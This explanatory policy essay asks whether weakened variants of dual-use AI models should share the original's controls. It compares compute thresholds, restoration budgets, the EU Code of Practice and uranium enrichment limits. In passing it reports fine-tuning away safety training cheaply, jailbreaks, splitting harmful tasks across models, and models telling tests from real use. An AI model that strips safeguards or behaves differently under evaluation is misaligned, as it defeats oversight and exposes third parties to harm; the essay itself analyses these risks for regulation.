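# When Less Hazardous Versions of Dual-Use AI Should Face the Same Controls as the Original

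## What reduced-risk variants are and why they need a rule

A reduced-risk variant is a version of a dangerous product, material or technology made or offered to be less hazardous than the original. The practice is much older than AI. Power stations run on uranium that holds far less of the fissile isotope than a bomb needs, vaccine laboratories work with weakened strains of a pathogen, and in the 1990s American software companies shipped encryption with shortened keys to customers abroad. In each case, governments had written controls for the original, and someone then had to decide whether they carried over to the weaker version. A control here means any legal or contractual duty that attaches to an item, such as a licence, an audit, a report or a limit on who may have it. AI developers now routinely produce weaker versions of their most capable models, and regulators have to decide whether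 the original's controls should apply to them too.

Weaker versions are attractive because many AI capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Finding flaws in software is a clear example. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected defenders early use of a model called Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The same search helps maintainers repair such flaws, as OpenBSD's did, and helps attackers exploit them if they learn of them first.

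*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes an all-or-nothing choice in which developers either release a dual-use capability and accept the misuse or withhold it and lose the benefits. Reduced-risk variants are an attempt to avoid this choice.

### How developers build and alter a model

A trained model consists of a very large set of learned numbers called model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it. Customers who use the model through the developer's servers can do these things only as far as the developer allows. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called "open-weight".

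Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 processor performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take roughly a thousand of these chips a year.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data. According to Heim and Koessler, it usually takes around 1% of the compute of the main training run. Developers use it for many things, including teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can use it to undo that teaching. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for less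 than $200 of computing.

A safety classifier is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the main model, that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It works only when people use the main model through a service that runs the classifier. Anyone who has the model's weights can run the model without it.

### Five kinds of variant

- A distilled model is a smaller or newer model, the student, that a developer trains on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Example: a company trains a cheap assistant for phones on several million answers from its flagship model.
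- A filtered model learns from data from which the developer first took out hazardous material. Example: a general-purpose language model that never sees papers on enhancing viruses.
- A partial variant is the original with a piece missing. Example: Roland and colleagues train one network with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, so that a developer can serve it with any of those modules switched off.
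- An access-restricted variant is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards or fewer permitted users. Example: Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public and offers Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of approved organisations.
- A reduced-compute variant limits computing power and leaves the model alone. Example: a cloud provider caps the power available to any customer who has not proved what the workload is, a measure that *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists against large-scale misuse. Chips slowed down for export belong here too.

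The most important difference between these variants for regulation is what has happened to the hazardous capability. In a filtered model it never formed, which makes it comparatively hard to bring out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a finding that filtering text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. However, Roland and colleagues tested their own models against only about half a million tokens (word fragments) of hazardous text, which they describe as the budget of a limited adversary. They expect that someone with much more data or compute would partly recover the capability even from a filtered model.

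Removal methods act after a model has learned a capability. One of them, unlearning, adjusts the finished model to erase the capability, but Roland and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a few examples quickly brought it back. Removing a whole module held up better in their tests, about as well as filtering. But the developer still has the module, and other customers may be using it on the same network.

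Blocking a capability leaves it in the model. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, or about biology and chemistry, an older model answers instead. Anthropic reports that more than 95% of sessions never trigger this, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. A cap on computing power limits how fast or how much someone can compute, but they may be able to make up the difference by taking longer or using a second supplier.

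Distilled models have no fixed place in this scheme. A student may miss a hazardous capability because the teacher's outputs never touched on it, or may pick it up along with everything else. Its smaller size is little help in telling which has happened. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, groups distillation with pruning (deleting parts of a model) and quantization (storing its weights less precisely) as ways to get a smaller model that inherits much of a larger one's behaviour at a fraction of its cost. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for outsiders trying to distil Fable 5, because the copy could reach the market without the safeguards. The method one firm uses to make a lighter product can therefore also be another firm's way around the controls.

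Residual capability is the hazardous capability a variant still has when released. Restoration means giving a variant back the capability its developer removed or blocked. It takes money, skill, data and time, and the price can range from $200 to more than most attackers could pay.

The variants also differ in how much of their other usefulness they lose. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to favour cyber defenders when granting access to AI, distinguishes measures that affect a model's general functionality from those that affect only its cyber capabilities. The general measures are easier to find but cruder, and they can make the model much less useful for everything else, just as slowing a chip also makes it slower for weather forecasting.

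### The question, and two ways to get it wrong

If an original is controlled, should a reduced-risk variant of it face the same controls, lighter ones, or none? Lighter controls might require only a report where the original needs a licence. Having no controls often means an exclusion, which is a regulator's decision to free a named variant from the duties on the original. Someone who thinks the original should never have been controlled will want the variant free as well, but that is a different argument.

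If a regulator exempts a variant that is still dangerous, the harm falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision, such as the owners of attacked systems or, with a pathogen, anyone. The developer may suffer little of it unless it is legally liable. How long the mistake lasts depends on how the model was released. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control order of June 12, 2026. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government lifted the order on June 30. Nobody can recall published weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, describes as having "no undo button".

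The opposite error is to burden a variant that is not dangerous. The burden falls first on the developer, who faces what Maldonado calls a "compliance tax" of risk frameworks, audits and reporting duties. It also falls on users. Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards broadly to release the model sooner, and for now most biology and chemistry questions go to the weaker model, including questions from people working on new therapies. Regulators also have less attention for other models when they must oversee harmless ones.

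Over-control can also produce the hazard it was meant to prevent. If a filtered model attracts exactly the same duties as an unfiltered one, the developer gets no legal benefit from paying for the filtering and perhaps accepting a less useful product. Some developers would filter anyway, for their reputation or from conviction. Others would presumably stop, and the public would end up with more of the original and less of the variant. How often developers would respond this way is an empirical question.

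The cost of audits is also easier for a legislature to see than the harm from a wrongly exempted variant. A company knows what it spends on audits and can report it, but the people who will be harmed don't know who they are until it happens.

### Why thresholds rely on proxies

Regulators can rarely measure hazard directly, so they use thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and applies heavier duties to whoever exceeds it. The quantity is generally a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the hazard. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, most risks vary continuously while a threshold divides them at one point, and a rule based on a number will favour whatever people can count.

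For AI, the usual proxy is training compute, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in several American laws. Heim and Koessler support this use of compute but call it a "very crude proxy". They reason that more compute tends to lower a model's loss, the measure of its prediction error, that lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and that greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Each correlation has exceptions, and the exceptions accumulate. The correlation between capability and risk is especially weak, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well the rest of society can cope.

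The main arguments for using compute are that developers can estimate it before training starts and cloud providers can verify it without seeing anything confidential. Test results, by contrast, exist only once there is a model to test, and effects on society appear only after release. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is also hard to game because, for a given training method, a developer who cuts compute also cuts capability.

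That last argument is sound for models that developers train from scratch, but much weaker for variants. Training compute can understate the capability of a distilled model, which may need little compute of its own yet have a good part of its teacher's capability. Bommasani and colleagues name distillation among the practices that make compute accounting complex. Filtering can lead to the opposite error, because a filtered model can have almost the same training compute as the unfiltered model but be less hazardous in the filtered field. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same training compute by construction. Fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, while adding little to the total.

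One response is to change how the rule works. A fixed numerical rule applies automatically. For example, American law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and a manufacturer can have a laboratory test whether a toy complies. Such rules are predictable and inexpensive to administer, but they go out of date, and companies can design to the threshold by making a product that falls just below the limit while keeping as much value as possible. Under a case-by-case standard, an official judges each item against stated criteria and can consider what the developer filtered or how strong a classifier is. But this takes time and expert staff, and the developer may not know the answer until the product is finished.

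It also matters who does the examining. Citing an earlier AI policy in New York, Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, most may conclude that it does not.

The two forms can be combined. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look, then use evaluations to determine which precautions to keep. They add that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and easier to reverse the duties based on it should be. On that view, a compute count could justify asking the maker of a variant for a report, but could hardly justify a ban.

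### Two starting positions

Even a good procedure needs a default for the period before anyone has examined the variant, and here there are two camps.

The rule would treat a variant as the original until its developer shows otherwise. The burden of proof should fall on the developer, who made the variant and knows what went into it. Testing may also miss dangerous capabilities before release, because *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. *Beyond the Binary* argues that the absence so far of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models is no evidence of their safety. Some companies already work from a similar presumption. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological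 weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

The other camp would control only what someone has shown to be hazardous. It expects the regulator to demonstrate marginal risk, meaning the risk an item adds beyond what people can already do with things available to them. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took roughly this position in 2024. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor models and to act as they improved. Maldonado wants the legal category to follow capabilities relevant to the feared harms. *The Open-Weight Paradox* raises the related objection that restrictions can miss their target, because researchers have also removed safeguards by fine-tuning closed commercial models, so keeping weights private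 blocks only one way of removing them.

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

Both camps would accept good evidence, but they disagree about variants that nobody has managed to test properly. This is a common problem for open-weight models, because rigorously estimating their worst behavior after people tamper with them is an unsolved problem, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The first default would keep such a variant under full control until that problem is solved, perhaps for years, even if the variant is harmless, while the second would exempt it for just as long. Someone could hold the first view about published weights, where a mistaken exemption is permanent, and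 the second about a model that its developer can switch off.

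## Four ways to compare a variant with its original

To call a variant "less hazardous" is to make a comparison, and a regulator can make it in at least four ways. Suppose a developer measures how often its models succeed at a hazardous task, such as breaking into a simulated company network. The regulator could then apply any of these tests:

- Relative reduction: how much less capable the variant is than the original. A drop from 40% success to 10% is a reduction of 75%.
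- Absolute capability: whether the variant, as released, still reaches a danger threshold. The original's score plays no part.
- Marginal risk: what the variant adds to what is already available.
- Capability after restoration: what the variant can do once someone has spent a stated budget on restoring it.

Relative reduction can be calculated from only two scores and is easy to publicize, but it is a poor guide to whether a variant needs controls. A variant that is 90% less capable than an extremely dangerous original may still be dangerous, while one that is only 5% less capable than an original just above the threshold may not need controls.

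The percentage also depends on what the developer measures. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models a cyberattack as a chain of phases and multiplies the probabilities of success at each phase. As an invented example, suppose the original succeeds at each of five phases 80% of the time and the variant 40%. The variant is half as likely to succeed at each phase, but about 97% less likely to complete the attack (1% instead of 33%).

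When an attacker has alternative routes, by contrast, removing one skill can have a limited effect on the overall chance of success. Anterola and colleagues give the chance of getting into a network by phishing or by exploiting a software flaw as 1 − (1 − p_phish)(1 − p_vuln). If the original's chances are 60% and 50%, it gets in 80% of the time. A variant that cannot exploit flaws still gets in 60% of the time, which is only a quarter less often.

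Marginal risk needs a baseline, and the unit need not be a test score. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm per year. For each kind of attack they multiply the number of attempts (N), the probability of success (P) and the harm per success (h), then subtract the same product for a world without AI:

added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

Under this formula, a weak variant could add more harm than a strong original if it were cheap enough for many more people to try. The model also has a multiplier for how the developer releases the AI. It is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for access limited to approved users, and possibly above 1 for published weights. An access-restricted variant would differ from its original mainly in this multiplier. Anterola and colleagues describe all their values as illustrative.

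### Capability after restoration as a formula

Let v be the variant and k a restoration budget. Then C*(v, k) is the highest hazardous capability that someone can reach from v at a restoration cost of k or less. The original's controls apply to v if

C*(v, k) ≥ T

where T is the danger threshold. If C*(v, k) is below T, the variant is a candidate for lighter controls or for none.

When k = 0, nobody restores anything, and the formula reduces to the absolute-capability test. C*(v, k) never falls as k grows, because a larger budget allows everything a smaller one does. At a large enough k every variant fails, because the budget would cover training the original from scratch. The regulator therefore has to set k well below the cost of getting the capability without the variant, or the result will not depend on the variant.

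Money is only part of k, because a specialist may do for a few hundred dollars what a novice could not do at any price. A usable k therefore describes an attacker, such as one competent programmer with $10,000 of cloud computing, public datasets and a month to spare. Restoring an access-restricted variant usually means finding a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and the budget is mostly hours of effort.

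C*(v, k) is hard to measure because it is a maximum over every possible method, including methods that nobody has thought of yet. If testers restore a variant to 35%, C*(v, k) is at least 35%. A failed attempt shows much less, because someone else may succeed with the same budget. Methods also improve, so an unchanged variant can cross T a year after release. A regulator can still impose controls at that point if the model runs on its developer's servers, but it is too late to do so if the weights have been published. This is a good reason to test variants with published weights against a larger k from the start.

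### A worked example

In this invented example, an original model succeeds on a test of hazardous capability 40% of the time. Its developer makes a variant that succeeds 5% of the time, but someone with a small budget can restore the variant to 35%. An open-weight model that anyone can download already scores 30%. The regulator has set T at 20%.

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction | 5% against the original's 40% | 87.5% less capable |
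| Absolute capability | 5% against T = 20% | Below the threshold |
| Marginal risk | 5% against the open model's 30% | Adds little |
| Capability after restoration | 35% against T = 20% | Above the threshold |

Relative reduction, absolute capability and marginal risk all favour the variant here, and all three use its score as released. An attacker who can easily raise that score from 5% to 35% has no reason to use the model unmodified, so the released score is the wrong one to use. For any T above 5% and up to 35%, the variant passes the absolute-capability test but fails the restoration test.

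Marginal risk and capability after restoration are harder to reconcile. The open model already scores above T, so attackers have a dangerous model whatever the regulator decides about the variant. Restoring the variant would bring it to 35%, only five points above the open model. Even that gap may overstate the variant's advantage, because an attacker could use the same budget to improve the open model instead. If that raised the open model to 38%, the restored variant would be the worse choice. A fair comparison therefore gives both models the same k.

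But an attacker can also use both models, and then the gain may be much larger than five points. If the variant can do everything the open model can and a little more, adding it raises the chance of success by five points. If the two succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.70 × 0.65), or 54.5%, which is 24.5 points more than the open model alone. A regulator who compares two average scores cannot tell these cases apart. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for developers from a non-profit that tests AI models, notes that people can also get around safeguards by breaking a harmful task into harmless-looking queries and splitting them among several models.

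The two tests give different results because C*(v, k) is evidence about whether the variant is dangerous, while marginal risk is evidence about whether controlling it would make anyone safer. In this example the variant is dangerous, but whether controlling it would help depends on how far the two models' abilities overlap.

### Who chooses k and T

T represents how much harm a society will accept, so a legislature, or a regulator answerable to one, should choose it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already set a level of harm. Anterola and colleagues summarise both laws as defining a catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. To turn this level into a test score, someone has to estimate how capable a model must be to create such a risk.

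The estimate will be rough. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from about $500 billion in worldwide damage a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion, so a regulator who relied on reported losses would greatly understate the existing harm that AI could increase. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any numerical threshold.

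The budget k is a factual assumption about who attackers are, what they know and what they can spend. Security agencies are better placed than legislators to make it, and they would probably choose different budgets for a lone criminal seeking ransom and a state-backed group seeking a pathogen. The developer should supply evidence but not have the final say, because it could make almost any variant pass by assuming an attacker with little money or skill. Roland and colleagues, for instance, chose their own k when they allowed their limited adversary half a million tokens of hazardous text.

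Both values will also need revision. If computing became cheaper and restoration methods better, a k fixed in dollars would become more demanding each year without anyone deciding to tighten it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers derive thresholds from the outcomes they want and keep a way to replace the metric as well as the number.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code of Practice

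In the European Union, developers largely choose both values themselves. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can show that they meet their safety and security duties under the EU's AI Act. The chairs who led the drafting say in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

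Developers who sign the Code define their own risk tiers, which serve as T. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The Code has no numerical k, but signatories must draw out a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, using methods that can include fine-tuning. They must also leave a safety margin for tests that understate a model's capability, for later improvements and for people getting around the safeguards.

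The Code's rule for weaker models applies separately to each "systemic risk". Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, and every signatory must assess at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model can therefore qualify under the rule for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

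The comparison starts from a "safe reference model". This is usually a model that has been through the Code's full risk assessment, been found to pose acceptable risk, and been reported to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these duties. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can also serve. In either case, the developer must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. Under the Code, developers are presumed to know enough about their own models, but about another company's model only if they have everything a full assessment would need, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

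According to Samwald and colleagues, a model may then count as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about than with the reference model.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, allowing for a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a small gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
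3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or the tools and access the model has that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is higher.

Again the developer must leave a safety margin, here for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

The developer of a qualifying model is exempt from four duties. It need not arrange independent outside evaluations as part of the full risk assessment. After release, it need not give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It need not publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also need not send the AI Office the six-monthly update otherwise required for a company's most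 capable models. A company whose models all qualify also need not publish a summary of its overall safety framework.

The variant faces lighter controls, but the developer still has substantial duties. It has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks, maintain safeguards, report serious incidents, and explain to the AI Office why both the reference model and the variant meet their conditions. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or bring the variant under the full set of duties.

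The talk *The EU Code of Practice* illustrates the clause with three Anthropic models of different sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. In its hypothetical example, a developer trains all three together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. The developer could then rely on the Opus assessment for Sonnet instead of repeating all of it.

The clause is stricter than a test of relative reduction, because the reference model must also be safe. If the original's risks are unacceptable, being much weaker does not help a variant under the Code. The developer would need a different reference model or a full assessment of the variant. The clause's weakness is that models on sale before the Code was published can serve as references without any assessment under it, so long as nothing else suggests that their risks are unacceptable.

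In the worked example, suppose the original is on sale behind safeguards that make its risk acceptable, and the developer wants to publish the variant's weights. The variant easily meets the benchmark condition if the developer uses its score as released. It should fail if the developer first fine-tunes it as an attacker would, or at least if the third condition is taken seriously, because the Code lists the way a model is released and its vulnerability to the removal of guardrails among the sources of risk. The developer still largely decides how much restoration to attempt, so a stated k would help.

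Earlier drafts contained a narrower idea, the "safely derived model". CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the third draft to March 11, 2025. In a template based largely on that draft, METR says that a developer making minor modifications to a model it has already assessed may skip some or all of the assessment if the reasons for accepting the original's risk clearly apply to the derivative. Hugging Face, which hosts models, welcomed the provision in its comments on the draft, *EU AI Act*, because it avoided duplicated effort.

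When METR (2025) updated the template that August for the final Code, it replaced the section on safely derived models with one on similarly safe or safer models. The final wording no longer requires one model to be derived from the other, so a developer can compare two models that it trained separately. A model derived from a safe one also doesn't qualify on that basis alone if its benchmark scores have gone up. This suits distilled and fine-tuned models, because their ancestry does not determine how hazardous they are.

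### How developers word their thresholds

Most large developers have also published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it examined. The wording of a threshold determines which of the four tests the company is applying, though the company often doesn't say which one it is.

In the policy that Anterola and colleagues reviewed in July 2026, OpenAI defines its cyberattack thresholds by absolute capability, with no reference to what attackers could do otherwise. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human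 help.

Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is closer to a measure of marginal risk. A model crosses it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", measured against a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold.

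OpenAI uses a different test for biological and chemical weapons. Its High threshold, as quoted by METR in December 2025, is based on meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's policy at that time also used a form of marginal risk, based on how far its AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. None of these definitions includes a restoration budget, although several of the policies commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing.

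Some of the thresholds are too vague for outsiders to apply. Anterola and colleagues found that companies had written them ad hoc, with limited justification, and often relied on private tests, so outsiders could not easily verify whether a model had crossed one. Google DeepMind's definition has no number for "sufficient", "high impact" or "severe". In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but conceded that the threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0, from February 2026, contains no threshold for cyberattacks, though Anthropic still evaluates its models for that capability.

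Better tests alone would not solve this. METR warns in its template for developers that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto a capacity for real-world harm. If nobody knows which score marks the dangerous level, a developer cannot show that its reduced-risk variant falls below it. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold, measured in a shared way, that companies could tighten but not loosen. They think this is feasible at the level of OpenAI's High threshold, which describes roughly the same harm as Google DeepMind's threshold. They see no prospect of it yet at the Critical level, which has no equivalent at the other two companies.

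### The argument over marginal risk

Critics of marginal risk object that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a regulator exempts any open-weight model that adds less than five points to the best one already available. Starting from an open model at 30%, developers could release models at 34%, 38%, 42%, 46% and 50%, and each would qualify because it adds only four points. After the third release, anyone could download a model better than the 40% original the controls were written for, and by then the original would qualify for the exemption too.

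Competition could speed this up. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's policy uses marginal risk to account for what other developers do. One company's release can therefore lower the marginal risk of the next company's. Anterola and colleagues also warn that when one company adopts weaker conditions, others face pressure to do the same.

The EU's Code contains a rule of this type. A model is exempt from the Code's security duties, which mainly protect its weights against theft, if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public. The reasoning is presumably that nobody needs to steal a model if they can download a better one for free. But every stronger open-weight release exempts more closed models, and whether a model is exempt depends heavily on how its developer measures capability. In the worked example, the open model scores 30%, so the variant is exempt at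 its released score of 5% but not at its restored score of 35%.

Defenders of the marginal comparison reply that a control is only worth having if it changes what attackers can do. Once a model that scores 30% is permanently and freely available, requiring a licence for an equivalent variant keeps almost no capability from anyone and still burdens honest users. Perhaps the regulator should have stopped the earlier model, but it cannot correct that mistake by restricting the later one. On this view, the problem in the five-release example is the allowance of five points per release. The regulator could keep the marginal comparison and limit the total increase across releases instead.

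A fixed baseline prevents earlier AI releases from counting in a new model's favour. OpenAI uses one when it compares models with the tools of 2021, as does Google DeepMind when it compares them with a world without generative AI. Against a baseline fixed at 30%, the release at 38% would already have exceeded the five-point allowance. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated. Eventually many ordinary models will let people do much more than they could in 2021, and a regulator who kept to that date would be controlling models no more dangerous than free ones.

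A regulator can reasonably use both baselines for different decisions. A fixed baseline suits decisions about publishing weights, because small steps add up and nobody can take them back. A moving one suits duties that the regulator can reimpose later, such as a company's duty to guard a model that is weaker than one anyone can download for free. Even a moving baseline should include only what is permanently available. A regulator who had counted Fable 5 as available to everyone could have approved a permanent release just before the export-control order of June 2026 took that model off the market.

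## Diluted materials: thresholds for uranium and chemicals

Diluting a hazardous material produces a reduced-risk variant, which regulators usually judge by concentration (the share of the hazardous substance in the material) and quantity (how much of it somebody holds). Uranium and toxic chemicals both have rules of this kind. In writing these rules, regulators had to answer the last section's question of how weak a variant must be before the original's controls stop applying.

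### Where the 20% line came from

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapon-grade uranium is typically above 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, sets its main threshold at 20%, classifying uranium below that level as low-enriched and the rest as highly enriched.

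*On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser) traces the limit to an American memorandum of 1954. President Eisenhower had offered to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and a government directive required that exported reactor fuel be "of less than weapons grade", but nobody had officially defined that phrase. Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a definition. He considered uranium enriched up to 10% safe in any quantity. Between 10% and 20%, he would allow exports only while a country's total holding stayed under a cap, which shrank as the enrichment rose. He wanted to prevent any foreign country from receiving enough for even one small nuclear explosive.

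Hafstad chose 20% enrichment as a compromise with what research reactors needed. Reactors built for weapon-grade fuel would need only about 20% to 25% more uranium-235 to run on the less enriched fuel, and he thought the switch would add little expense and make them only slightly less useful.

The cap on quantity soon failed because American companies sold larger reactors than the very low-power ones Hafstad had assumed most customers would want. The first fuel load for just one of these could take up most of a country's allowance. In 1958 the United States gave up the enrichment limit too and began exporting weapon-grade uranium, almost 18 tons of it by 1978. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), from an international panel of experts on nuclear materials, counts about forty countries without nuclear weapons that received such fuel from the United States or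 the Soviet Union. India's first nuclear test in 1974 prompted the return of the 20% limit for new reactor exports, but the cap on quantity never came back. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the two suppliers worked together to convert the older reactors to fuel enriched to 19.75%.

The same thing happened to security rules within the United States. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) report that the Atomic Energy Commission exempted uranium enriched below 20% from these rules in any quantity, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over civilian regulation, adopted 20% as the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium in 1979. The reasons are still classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators had research reactors in mind, each of which held too little uranium for a weapon, and thought simultaneous thefts from several reactors were implausible. An industry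 panel had also expected plutonium to become the main reactor fuel, in which case the marginal risk from uranium just below 20% would have been small, but plutonium never became the main fuel.

By then, people were treating the 20% limit, a compromise about research reactors, as a fact of physics. A 1980 international study, which Brown and Glaser quote, called 20% a "fully adequate isotopic barrier". In 1984, J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told Congress that uranium enriched to only 10% could be used in weapons, but the limit stayed at 20%.

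### Significant quantities

The IAEA does use quantity, but to plan inspections, not to cap what a country may hold. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, cites the agency's definition of a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". That amount is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA classes highly enriched uranium as "direct-use" material and low-enriched uranium as "indirect-use" material, which by its definition needs further enrichment or conversion before anyone could make a weapon from it.

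The jump at 20% produces odd results. At 20% enrichment, a significant quantity is 125 kilograms of uranium. At 19.75%, it is about 380 kilograms, although the two materials are almost identical. Below 20%, the count depends only on the mass of uranium-235. Fuel containing 75 kilograms of uranium-235 therefore counts as one significant quantity whether it is enriched to 4% or 19.75%, even though the 19.75% fuel is much closer to weapon-grade.

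Moore warns against reading the figures as the minimum needed for a bomb. They include an allowance for material lost in processing, and they are used to set how often inspectors must visit so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. They also depend on assumptions about the adversary, as the restoration budget k did in the last section. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms, while the IAEA uses 8. If the IAEA switched to the lower figure, it would need about twice as many inspections, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. Its member states therefore have a financial reason to keep the current figures.

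Diplomatic deadlines have also shaped such criteria. According to a declassified NRC paper, the State Department sent a cable two days before talks began in Europe, proposing numerical criteria for international safeguards on plutonium and uranium. The NRC had not cleared the cable or taken part in the three weeks of revisions before it was sent.

### Why 20% is most of the way to 90%

Enriching natural uranium to 20% takes most of the effort needed to reach weapon-grade, about 90%, even though 20% is less than a quarter of that figure. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4%, an enrichment plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms. Going from 4% to 20% means removing another 140, and going from 20% to 90% only about 27 more.

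Effort follows a pattern similar to the number of atoms removed, though the two are not exactly proportional. By the industry's standard measure, about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90% enrichment is done by 5%, and about nine-tenths by 20%.

This remaining tenth is the work needed to restore the material, and its difficulty depends greatly on who is doing it. A government with an enrichment plant may find it a small task. A terrorist group, or a government without a plant, may be unable to do it at all, since Kemp and colleagues note that only a handful of countries control the necessary technology. Ordinary 3% to 5% fuel is therefore reasonably safe to sell to a country that cannot enrich it, even though most of the work has already been done. That safety depends as much on controls on enrichment plants as on dilution.

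### The dispute over fuel just below the line

Between 2018 and 2024, American industry and government became much more interested in high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, the upper part of the low-enriched range. Kemp and colleagues define it as uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%, while some others start at 5%. Many designs for small or advanced reactors need it. Most designers favour 19.75%, just under the legal limit, because more uranium-235 nearly always makes a reactor easier to design.

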